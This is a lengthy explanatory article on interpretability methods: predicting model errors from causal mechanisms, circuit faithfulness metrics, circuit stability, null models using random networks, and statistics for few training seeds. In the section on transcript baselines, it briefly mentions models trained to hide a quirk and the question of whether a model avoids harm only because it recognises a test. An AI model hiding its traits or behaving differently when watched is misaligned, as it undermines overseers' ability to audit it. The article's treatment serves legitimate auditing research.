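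To find where the network stores this variable, the researchers use two inputs, a base and a source. The base might be "Mary and John were working at the shop. John decided to give a drink to", where the answer is the first name, "Mary". The source might be "Alice and Bob were working at the park. Alice decided to give a book to", where the answer is the second name, "Bob". They run the model on the base, replace part of its activations with the same part from the source, and let it finish. If that part carries only the position, the output changes from "Mary" to "John". An output of "Bob" would suggest that the part carries the name itself, and "Mary" would suggest that the model takes the position from somewhere else.

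The swap is known as an interchange intervention. The swapped part is a subspace, meaning the component of the activations along a chosen set of directions:

new activation = base activation − base component in the subspace + source component in the subspace

A training procedure, Distributed Alignment Search, adjusts the directions so that as many swaps as possible give the answer the hypothesis implies, without changing the network's weights. The share of swaps that give this answer is the interchange intervention accuracy, one of several scores for how well a proposed mechanism matches a network. Huang and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs of inputs that the model had answered correctly. For the names, they used 256 directions in layers 9 to 12, at the second occurrence of the repeated name.

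### Two predictors

Counterfactual simulation uses the new input as the source and a set of correctly answered inputs as bases. Suppose the model answers a new sentence with the second name. If it used the usual mechanism, copying its position component into the base sentences should make the model write the second name there too. If it does in 19 of 20 bases, the score is 0.95 and the answer is probably right. If it does in only 11, the model may have reached its answer another way, and the answer is less trustworthy. This method needs no examples of wrong answers, but the model has to run again for every base.

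For the names, the paper lets the researcher infer the expected position from either the model's answer or the new sentence. Using the sentence would make a good score less impressive, because anyone who can infer the position from it already knows the right answer.

Value probing takes less compute. The researchers train a linear classifier to read the variable's value, here "first" or "second", from the located subspace. The score for a new input is the probability of the more likely value, so 0.98 suggests a right answer and 0.55 a doubtful one. If the model computes the wrong value but represents it clearly, the score is high even though the answer is wrong.

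### The score and the baselines

Huang and colleagues scored each method by AUROC, which here measures how reliably right answers score higher than wrong ones (0.5 is chance). Their test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a good AUROC can make a method look more useful than it is. If a cut-off catches 80% of wrong answers and also flags 20% of right ones, then 80% of the flagged answers in a balanced test set are wrong, but only about 14% of the flagged answers are wrong for a model that is right 96% of the time.

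One baseline was the model's confidence, measured as the average log probability of the tokens it wrote. The researchers averaged over either the first few tokens or the answer itself, at two temperatures (a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even), giving four variants. The other baseline was an ordinary probe, trained on examples of right and wrong answers. Its input was the activations either at the last token of the prompt or at places that play no part in the supposed mechanism.

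There were five tasks:

- Names: output the name that occurs only once.
- Prices: say whether an item's price lies between two limits.
- Cities: name the country a city is in.
- Exams: answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU.
- Harry Potter: name the book a passage comes from, after an instruction to pretend not to know the series. The right response is not to reveal it.

On familiar inputs, knowing the mechanism often gave no advantage. The last-token probe scored higher than counterfactual simulation on prices (0.955 to 0.907), Harry Potter (0.940 to 0.919) and exams (0.804 to 0.785). Confidence scored highest on exams, at 0.810.

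### Results on changed inputs

The researchers then changed each task in two ways that should not affect how to solve it. In an example on Huang and colleagues' poster, relabelling the options of an algebra question from A–D to Alpha–Delta changes the model's answer from 4, which is correct, to 6. The table shows the AUROC for eight of the ten changes, with the best of the four confidence variants and the better of the two ordinary probes.

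| Change | Model's accuracy (%) | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names: Chinese names | 98 → 83 | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Prices: new currency symbol | 96 → 91 | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Cities: two examples from one country | 90 → 78 | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Exams: extra option "The correct answer is A" | 65 → 55 | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
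| Harry Potter: reworded request | 97 → 92 | 0.739 | 0.660 | 0.649 | 0.772 |
| Cities: labels in another language | 90 → 86 | 0.908 | 0.812 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Exams: relabelled options | 65 → 60 | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 97 → 96 | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation also did best on the other two changes, typing errors in the price question and a reworded names task. Its margin over the best baseline is above 0.2 for Chinese names and new currency symbols, but only 0.03 to 0.04 in three other rows. For the reworded Harry Potter request, the margin is smaller than the standard deviation over three random splits of the data (0.056). A baseline did best in the last two rows. Value probing did worse than counterfactual simulation in every row except the relabelled exam options.

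Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 13.84 percentage points over earlier baselines. Against the best baseline in each row of the table, the average gain is about half that, 7 points. This second comparison favors the baselines, because a user wouldn't know in advance which one to trust. The confidence variant that scored 0.931 on longer passages scored 0.491, no better than chance, when the request was reworded. On the familiar passages, it did slightly worse than the variant based on the first few tokens, which scored only 0.626 on the longer ones.

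The contrast between causal and non-causal features is also less general than the ten changes suggest. For exams and Harry Potter, the causal variable is at the last token of the prompt, where the "non-causal" probe was already reading, so the two probes scored almost the same. Moving the same kind of probe to the causal variable improved the score in all three other tasks, by 0.02 for typing errors and by about 0.2 for Chinese names. But in the reworded names task, a probe on features outside the mechanism scored 0.749, higher than the 0.665 for a probe at the causal variable.

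All the results on changed inputs come from one model. The researchers also tried the city task on other Llama models, but only with familiar inputs. Counterfactual simulation scored slightly higher than confidence in the 8-billion-parameter base model (0.892 to 0.867) and much higher in a 13-billion-parameter chat model (0.877 to 0.649). They did not run counterfactual simulation on a 70-billion-parameter model because it required too much computation.

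### Why a mechanism has to beat confidence

A further experiment with the city task shows how the margin depends on the size of the change. The prompt began with two example cities from a single country, which may tempt the model to repeat that country. With Vietnamese examples, accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.932 and confidence 0.933. With examples from Zimbabwe, accuracy was 82% and the scores were 0.947 and 0.898. With examples from Suriname, they were 0.931 and 0.739. (The appendix gives the accuracy for Suriname as 72%, although the main results list 78% beside the same scores.)

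The model's output probabilities rank its answers to the Vietnamese examples as well as the mechanism does. Without that baseline, the mechanism's score of 0.932 would look like excellent evidence that it explains the model's successes. The similar performance is expected because any mechanism that affects the answer does so by changing the output probabilities. Knowing the mechanism helps when those probabilities are misleading, for instance when an unfamiliar prompt makes the model confidently wrong. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose changes that lowered accuracy, so their average gain probably overstates what a user would see after a mild change.

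The mechanism also has to cover the part of the task where the errors arise. For the exams, the researchers knew only how the model selects one of several listed options, a step shared by questions on law and algebra. This step can work as usual and the model can still answer wrongly, if the rest of its computation favors the wrong option.

### Separating explanations that fit the same data

Testing on new inputs can also distinguish between two explanations of one feature. In their position paper, Lee and colleagues describe an imaginary translation model that renders "The doctor lost a stethoscope" as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio", choosing the masculine "el" although the English sentence gives no gender. One neuron determines this choice. In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron might respond to the profession or to male gender. Both explanations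 fit those data perfectly, and repeating the measurement on similar sentences would confirm both.

The two explanations predict different results for other sentences. If the neuron responds to the profession, it should be active for a doctor who is a woman and inactive for a nurse who is a man. If it responds to gender, the results should be reversed. Activity in both cases would count against both explanations as stated. The difference matters in practice because the first explanation implies that the model infers gender from a stereotype, while under the second, disabling the neuron might only damage correct grammar.

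New data can distinguish between two explanations only if the explanations predict different results. A neuron that responds to doctors only when they are the subject of the sentence would pass the same test as one that responds to all doctors. A failed prediction can also be hard to interpret, because a feature's role may depend on the kind of text. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers found in chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

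### Causes that don't predict, and predictors that aren't causes

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour, but their results show that not all such features do. Some features in early layers had strong effects in swaps but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, a November 2026 preprint, applies both methods to a model's verdicts on whether programs are correct and draws the same distinction. A high interchange intervention accuracy shows that a subspace controls the verdict, but the verdict may be wrong.

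Other work suggests that a useful predictor need not cause the behaviour it predicts. In a workshop paper, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that classify strings of brackets as balanced or not. The training data left the rule ambiguous, but the researchers could predict how models would treat new kinds of string by observing their attention patterns, without intervening. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) extends this work to models that form English questions. Across many bracket models, attention patterns that track violations of the rule predicted which models would generalise hierarchically, even though interventions suggested that these patterns suppress that behaviour.

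An attention pattern can reveal what kind of solution a network has learned even while working against that solution. Similarly, brakes slow a car down, but cars with large brakes tend to be fast because manufacturers fit them to cars with powerful engines. The bracket studies therefore count against the general claim that only causal features can predict. They don't contradict the measurements of Huang and colleagues, who predicted which inputs a single model would get wrong, whereas the bracket studies predicted which models would follow a rule.

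### A transcript as the baseline

The most extensive recent test of predictive value had a negative result. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) describes an automated system that finds odd behaviour in language models and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed the parameters a and b, the model made the error in 1 of 30.

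The researchers asked a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, to estimate the probability that a given edit in such an experiment would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the rate by at most 15. In one condition, Opus had only the transcript. In the others, it could also use one of three tools for reading the target model's activations: sparse autoencoders and two kinds of model trained to describe activations in words. None of the tools improved Opus's predictions for either of two target models, and the result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus.

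The tools changed some answers, but misleading or missing information offset the helpful cases. Their output usually described the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the transcript already showed, but rarely connected the two. One tool's output included an explicit statement of the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

This is not a failed replication of counterfactual simulation. Karvonen and colleagues excluded every method that intervenes on the model, because an intervention could come close to running the experiment being predicted. A careful reader also has an advantage on their questions, since each answer depends on a visible part of the prompt. In a comment under the accompanying post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers expects such tools to be more useful where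 behavioural tests are difficult, for example in finding out whether a model avoided serious harm only because it recognised a test.

The same tools had clearly helped in earlier studies, where researchers trained a model to hide a quirk and an investigator had to find it. Anthropic, where most of the team works, also uses such tools in the safety reports it publishes with its models. According to the post, most of these case studies lack a comparison with someone who only reads the transcript, so it is generally impossible to tell how much evidence the tools added.

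## Circuit scores and untrained networks

When researchers publish a circuit, they usually give the percentage of the behaviour that it accounts for. That percentage depends both on the network and on how they disabled everything outside the circuit. The best-known example is 87%, for the circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences like the one about Mary and John.

### Where 87% comes from

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. In this account, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others turn attention away from both occurrences, and heads called name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

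To see what the circuit can do alone, the researchers ablated, or disabled, every head outside it. They replaced each head's activation with its average over sentences of the same form but with three unrelated names. The average preserves what these sentences have in common, such as their grammar, and removes the information about which name should come next. They then compared the logit gap, which is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John", with and without the ablation. The full model's average gap was 3.56, and the circuit's differed from it by 0.46:

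(3.56 − 0.46) / 3.56 = 3.10 / 3.56 = 0.87

Researchers call this score faithfulness. A high score doesn't mean the circuit contains everything the model uses. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the gap fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. Hu and colleagues describe a similar effect in zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region.

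Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two did behave alike when the researchers removed heads at random or one functional group at a time. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left the two gaps up to 3.09 apart, 87% of the original gap. A smaller circuit without the backup heads scored better on faithfulness than the published one, matching the full model's gap to within 0.1, but did much worse on completeness when the researchers removed heads at random.

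Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that would make the model fail. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They added a sentence about Mary before the one in which John gives something away, so that each name occurred twice. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23% of these passages, compared with 0.7% of the ordinary sentences. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. They admit that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

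### One circuit, many scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two used the same method. It then measures the GPT-2 circuit again, changing one methodological choice at a time.

| Change to the measurement | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- |
| Disable connections between heads, not whole heads | Much higher |
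| Use activations from another sentence, not an average | Lower |
| Ignore the word positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more sentences to get the replacement | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

The first change matters most for the original claim, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular word positions. Disabling all other connections therefore tests the claim most closely. With those connections disabled, the median score was well over 100%.

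The last change involves only arithmetic. Suppose the full model's gap is 4.0 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3.2 and 1.0. The average gaps are 2.25 and 2.1, so the circuit scores 93%. Scored separately, the two sentences get 80% and 200%, which average 140%. On real sentences, Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and that a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore hide large errors in both directions.

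A faithfulness score can exceed 100%, so it is not a share. This can happen, for instance, when ablation also disables heads that push against the right answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48, or 348%, for one circuit and 0.07 for another. The scores slowly but unsteadily approached 1 as the researchers added more components.

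There is often no single correct way to disable the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network compiled from a program, so its true computation was known. The network calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input of a given length. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information, so the connection appears to belong to the circuit, but replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, so it appears not to belong. An earlier study tested three circuit-finding algorithms that replaced activations but judged them against the circuit found by zeroing, so all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

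A percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows which ablation produced it. For the names task, setting heads to zero tests both whether the circuit can predict that a name should come next and whether it picks the right one. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages provides the information that a name should come next, so it tests only whether the circuit picks the right name.

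### How much the circuit itself changes

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand. Later methods automatically estimate how much each connection affects the output, average the estimates over a dataset and keep the most important connections. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026; first posted in October 2025) examined how much the resulting circuit depends on the data and settings. It covered GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: choosing the right name, making a verb agree with its subject, and ending a date range with a later year.

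They created 100 new datasets by bootstrapping, drawing examples from the original dataset with replacement so that some occur several times and others not at all. They repeated the whole search on each new dataset. In other experiments, they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no shared connections.

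| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Circuit's answer differed from the model's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrapped data | 0.561 | 44% |
| Newly generated data | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

If two circuits have 20 connections each, an index of 0.561 means they share about 14, and an index of 0.79 means they share about 18. The gap between the first two rows is odd, because bootstrapped datasets should differ from each other about as much as new datasets of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. Differences in dataset size could also contribute to the gap.

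To find the source of the instability, they calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, one input at a time. The standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean. This variation alone would not necessarily make a circuit unstable, since averaging over 100 inputs would reduce the error to about 5% of the mean. But the fast estimates that most methods use often had a standard deviation larger than their mean. The search also ends with a cut-off. If two connections have average effects of 0.49 and 0.51 and the cut-off is 0.50, an error of a few percent can change which of them the circuit includes.

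Search settings can matter more than the data. On the year task, one method produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama model, depending on how it averaged the estimates and which replacement activations it used. The circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet they disagreed with the full model about equally often, in 20% and 19% of cases. Miller and colleagues argue that changing the replacement activations changes the task the circuit has to perform, so part of the difference between the circuits is legitimate.

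Even unlimited data may not single out one circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, gives the example of a model that copies its input to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit with only A or only B gives the same output as the model for every input. To tell either circuit apart from the full model, a researcher has to intervene on the nodes separately. If she sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the full model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still outputs 0.

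Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrapped datasets, along with the variation in the circuit's error. They tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, though their own bootstrap average is lower. They also want researchers to justify their settings and vary the strength of the intervention. The index counts every connection equally, so it could be low even when the few important connections stay the same and only minor ones change. The algorithm might also stay the same while its parts change, as in the work Hu and colleagues cite on circuits during training.

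### A test set that nobody can tune to

If a researcher can choose among so many measurements, she can also choose the one that favours her method. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fixed most of these choices for everyone. The benchmark supplies the tasks, the models and the input that provides the replacement for each example. Its faithfulness score also subtracts the gap that remains when every component is disabled:

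faithfulness = (circuit's gap − empty gap) / (full model's gap − empty gap)

Suppose the full model's gap is 4.0, the circuit's is 3.4 and the empty gap is 1.0. The simple ratio is 3.4 / 4.0 = 85%. The benchmark first subtracts the empty gap, which exists without the circuit, from both numbers, so its score is 2.4 / 3.0 = 80%. Each method must produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and the benchmark summarizes their scores in two ways. The first summary treats higher scores as better, while the second measures the distance from 100%, so a circuit that scores 140% does well on the first and badly on the second.

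Researchers can download the training, tuning and public test data, but nobody outside the project sees the private test set. Researchers upload their circuits, and the benchmark's operators evaluate them. In the names task, the private sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data, so a circuit that works only for familiar names would lose points.

This addresses the problem that Hofman and colleagues found in their interviews, where students would have reused the test data after a disappointing score. The protection is incomplete, because someone can still submit many circuits and keep the one that scores best. Fixing the ablation also makes scores comparable, but that ablation may not be right for every question. On the benchmark, sparse autoencoder features were no better than individual neurons for locating causal variables, and Mueller and colleagues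 got the best results with Distributed Alignment Search.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes. The usual analysis tested each cube for a response, and some tested positive. The salmon was a null model, a case in which the claimed effect is absent by construction, so every positive result had to be false.

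The error came from running many tests without correcting for their number. As with the 24 versions of a steering experiment, the chance of a lucky success grows with every test. For 20 independent tests at the 5% level of effects that don't exist, the chance of at least one positive result is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 1 − 0.358 = 0.642

or about 64%. An interpretability researcher can easily run more tests than that. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing each head once gives about 7 false positives on average. With three measures of success there are 432 tests and about 22 false positives. The tests are rarely independent, because neighbouring layers contain much of the same information. This makes false positives tend to occur together, but it doesn't change their average number.

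*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the effect with BERT, an older Google language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and looked for directions in the activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. Several directions across the layers were statistically significant at the 5% level, although the network had learned nothing.

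### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each needs a p-value of at most 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The chance of any false positive is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. With one test for each of 144 heads, the threshold falls to about 0.00035, so the tests can miss many real effects.

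The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass, rather than the chance of having any. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no effect.) With 20 tests, she compares the smallest with 1/20 of 0.05, the second with 2/20 of 0.05, and so on, then accepts every result up to the last one whose p-value is below its limit. For example, if the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.009, and the rest are above 0.05, the first four limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so all four results pass. Bonferroni would accept only the first. The procedure suits a search for heads worth studying further, where a few false positives are tolerable. Its guarantee covers independent tests and some common kinds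 of dependence.

A researcher can also repeat the entire search on data with shuffled labels and record only the best score each time. The best head in the real data passes if it outscores the best head in at least 95% of the shuffled searches. This accounts for any dependence between heads, because the shuffled searches contain the same dependence. Alternatively, the researcher can choose the head using one half of the data and test only that head on the other half.

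All these methods need the true number of tests, including those on layers and measures that the researcher tried and dropped. They also correct only for chance findings, and some untrained networks produce results far above chance that no such correction will remove.

### Comparing with many random networks

A probe trained on the random BERT network predicted the sentiment of the reviews better than chance. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, so the probe can learn that "dreadful" tends to occur in negative reviews. This information comes from the text, not from anything the network learned.

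*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes running the same analysis on many random networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. To pass a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, a researcher would need at least 399 random networks. She can avoid the correction by searching all the layers of each random network and keeping its best score, which turns the search into a single test.

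The position paper uses the formula to compare the trained BERT network with 100 random versions. For sentiment, probes at every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes at the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already present in the words themselves, and the comparison is meant to measure how much the trained network adds.

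### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder like the one in the holonomy study can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model explain them. The model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes an explanation, such as "words for family members". It then reads more passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The better it separates correct from incorrect marks, the higher the score.

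Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this score on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models and on three random versions of each:

- the model's weights before any training
- all weights replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance as the trained ones
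- the same replacement, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, left in place

The control was the trained model with a fresh random vector for every token, so a repeated word had a different vector each time. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored more clearly above the random ones. On other standard measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the activations, the random versions also tended to be closer to the trained model than to the control.

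In the random networks, most features responded to one token or a few. A feature that is active only on the word "the" is easy to explain correctly, so it gets a high score. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but a wider range doesn't raise a feature's score.

Two earlier studies did find differences between trained and random models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. In 2024, another group found that sparse autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues answer that the first result agrees with the larger gap they saw in small models. They consider chess a different case, because useful concepts in language are usually rare in any given text,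 while a useful chess concept need not be rare. The autoencoders may also be describing the random network correctly, since passing on the identity of each word is a simple computation. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility, and they don't claim that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained models, but their result counts against using a high average score as evidence of such features.

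The test passages can also reveal the answers. Chen's October 2026 preprint, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small. In passages where the feature was active, the strongest activation was almost always on the middle token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without reading the explanation, averaged 97.9% accuracy over correct and incorrect marks, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the explanations. The stored tests did not include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. With randomly placed incorrect marks, the rule's advantage was no longer statistically significant. A rule that only counted the marks still reached 96.9%.

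This doesn't prove that the language models used the shortcut. In the few cases where the position of the marks pointed to the wrong answer, the models rarely chose that answer. Heap and colleagues' control is also reassuring, because it stayed near chance under a similar scoring process. But a score is convincing only if it beats the best rule that ignores the explanation. Chen also recommends shuffling the explanations between features. On ordinary passages cut at random points, one scorer's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 with the right explanation and at 0.013 with a shuffled one.

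### When a random network is the wrong null

The claim determines which null model is useful. A fully random network suits the claim that training produced some information, as in the test that compared a probe for a maze's starting cell on trained and untrained models. If the claim is that the model's layers compute the information, the null model should keep the trained embeddings and randomize only the layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this comparison with probes that predict a place's location from its name in Pythia-160M. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. With a fully random network as the baseline, the layers would have appeared to compute geographic information that was already in the embeddings.

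Random weights can also differ from trained ones in ways unrelated to what the model learned. Training usually changes the size of the weights, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer. In the study by Heap and colleagues, random networks with weights of the trained size resembled the trained model more closely than the network before training did. Comparing the trained model only with the network before training would have overstated the effect of what the model had learned.

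A random network is almost useless as a comparison for a faithfulness score. It scores "Mary" and "John" about equally, so the full network's gap between them is close to zero, and dividing by that gap gives meaningless percentages. Heap and colleagues left out random networks for a similar reason when they measured how well a model still predicts text after an autoencoder has rebuilt its activations. A better comparison for a circuit of 26 heads is many random sets of 26 heads from the same trained model, under the same ablation. If a large share of them also scored 87%, the published circuit would not be special. For a steering direction, the equivalent is a random direction of the same size, which Agarwal and colleagues included in their test of sign errors.

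## What three seeds and five doses can show

A circuit can outperform a thousand random sets of heads and still describe only one trained network. Many studies use three seeds to test whether another training run would give the same result. The arithmetic for such small samples is simple enough for a pocket calculator.

### Six hundred answers from three runs

Suppose a researcher trains a model with three seeds and tests each run on 200 prompts. She has 600 answers, but answers from the same run tend to be alike, because a run that learned the rule well does better on most prompts. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variation that lies between runs, so it is 0 if all runs behave alike and 1 if every answer within a run has the same score. With m answers per run, grouping multiplies the variance of the overall average by a factor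 called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.2 = 40.8, so the 600 answers measure the average about as precisely as 600 / 40.8 ≈ 15 independent ones. At an average accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 13 percentage points, while a formula that ignores which run each answer came from gives 2 points.

Adding prompts hardly helps. Three runs of 2,000 prompts each are equivalent to 15.0 independent answers, and three runs of 20 prompts each are still equivalent to 12.5. Ten runs of 20 prompts each give only 200 answers, but these are equivalent to 42 independent ones. The formula also assumes that each run uses different prompts. If all runs use the same prompts, they share an additional error from the choice of prompts.

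*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) urges language model developers to make this kind of correction when test questions come in related groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and grouping them by passage gave 1.34. On another reading test, RACE-H, the correction increased the standard error by only about 10%. These error bars reflect how one trained model's score varies with the choice of questions, but not how scores vary between training runs.

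*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) initially compared training recipes as if repeating a recipe would produce the same score. It reports that when only the seed changed, the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the variation error bars usually show.

Some claims need a unit other than the run. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) studies models trained on long-term records of people and households, and it makes claims about people and households in general, so those are its units. The seeds still matter. When the researchers averaged over seeds and then resampled the households, one effect of 0.0037 had a 95% interval from 0.0004 to 0.0075. When the resampling also allowed for differences between seeds, the interval ran from −0.0031 to 0.0128, and they reported no effect.

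### Intervals from a handful of runs

With one score per run, the usual 95% interval for the average is

average ± t × s / √n

where n is the number of runs and s is the standard deviation of their scores. For large n, t is 1.96, the value from the normal distribution. With three runs it is 4.30, because three scores give only a rough idea of the true spread. The interval is then ±4.30 / 1.73, or ±2.48 standard deviations. The normal formula gives ±1.13, less than half as much, and an interval of that width contains the true average only 81% of the time.

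| Runs | 95% interval (in s) | Normal formula (in s) | True coverage of the normal formula | Difference detected 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | ±2.48 | ±1.13 | 81% | 3.1 standard deviations |
| 5 | ±1.24 | ±0.88 | 88% | 2.0 |
| 10 | ±0.72 | ±0.62 | 92% | 1.3 |
| 30 | ±0.37 | ±0.36 | 94% | 0.7 |

The last column is about power, the chance of detecting a real effect, when comparing two conditions with that number of runs in each. With three runs per condition, the averages have to differ by about three standard deviations for a two-sided test at the 5% level to usually detect the difference. Going from three runs to five halves the width of the interval, the largest reduction per added run in the table.

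Some recent studies follow this practice. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) treats its three training seeds as the units, uses the wide intervals that three runs require, and never counts resampled data from one checkpoint as extra runs. Marosi and Antal also define the unit as a training run from one seed and identify the parts of their study that have only one run.

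The t interval assumes that scores from different seeds are roughly normally distributed, which three runs can't confirm. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained one checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model eight times on arithmetic problems, with rewards assigned at random. Accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 26.8 points, but the gain came from four runs, which ended between 59% and 77.5%. The other four must have ended, on average, within 6 points of where they started.

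If half of all runs take off like this and half don't, three seeds will all be of the same kind one time in four. Their results would then be fairly similar, and their narrow interval would probably miss the true average. Plotting every run as a point, as Mao and colleagues do, gives readers a chance to see such a split. Reporting only the best run is much less informative. In another of their experiments, the best of 16 runs reached 80%, although the average gain was only 4.5 points. The best result also tends to rise with more runs, even if the method stays the same.

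### When all three seeds agree

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, report that the pronoun rule disappeared in all three seeds when they changed every "she" after a girl's name to "he". To see how many exceptions such a result allows, let q be the share of runs that would keep the rule. The chance of seeing no exception in three runs is (1 − q)³. Setting this to 5% gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 0.63

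so a true exception rate as high as 63% is compatible with the result at the one-sided 95% level. With ten runs and no exceptions, the limit is 26%, and getting it below 5% takes 59 runs. Howe's rule for forecasting induction heads was right in 10 of 10 new runs with a wider model, which is compatible with a true success rate of 74%. These limits use only the count, and other evidence can justify more confidence.

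Having only three seeds also limits comparisons between conditions. Suppose a researcher trains an edited and an unedited model with each seed, and the edited model scores lower every time. If the edit had no effect, the edited model would be equally likely to score higher or lower in each pair, so all three differences would have the same sign with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. This is the lowest two-sided p-value that the sign test can give with three pairs. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six pairs.

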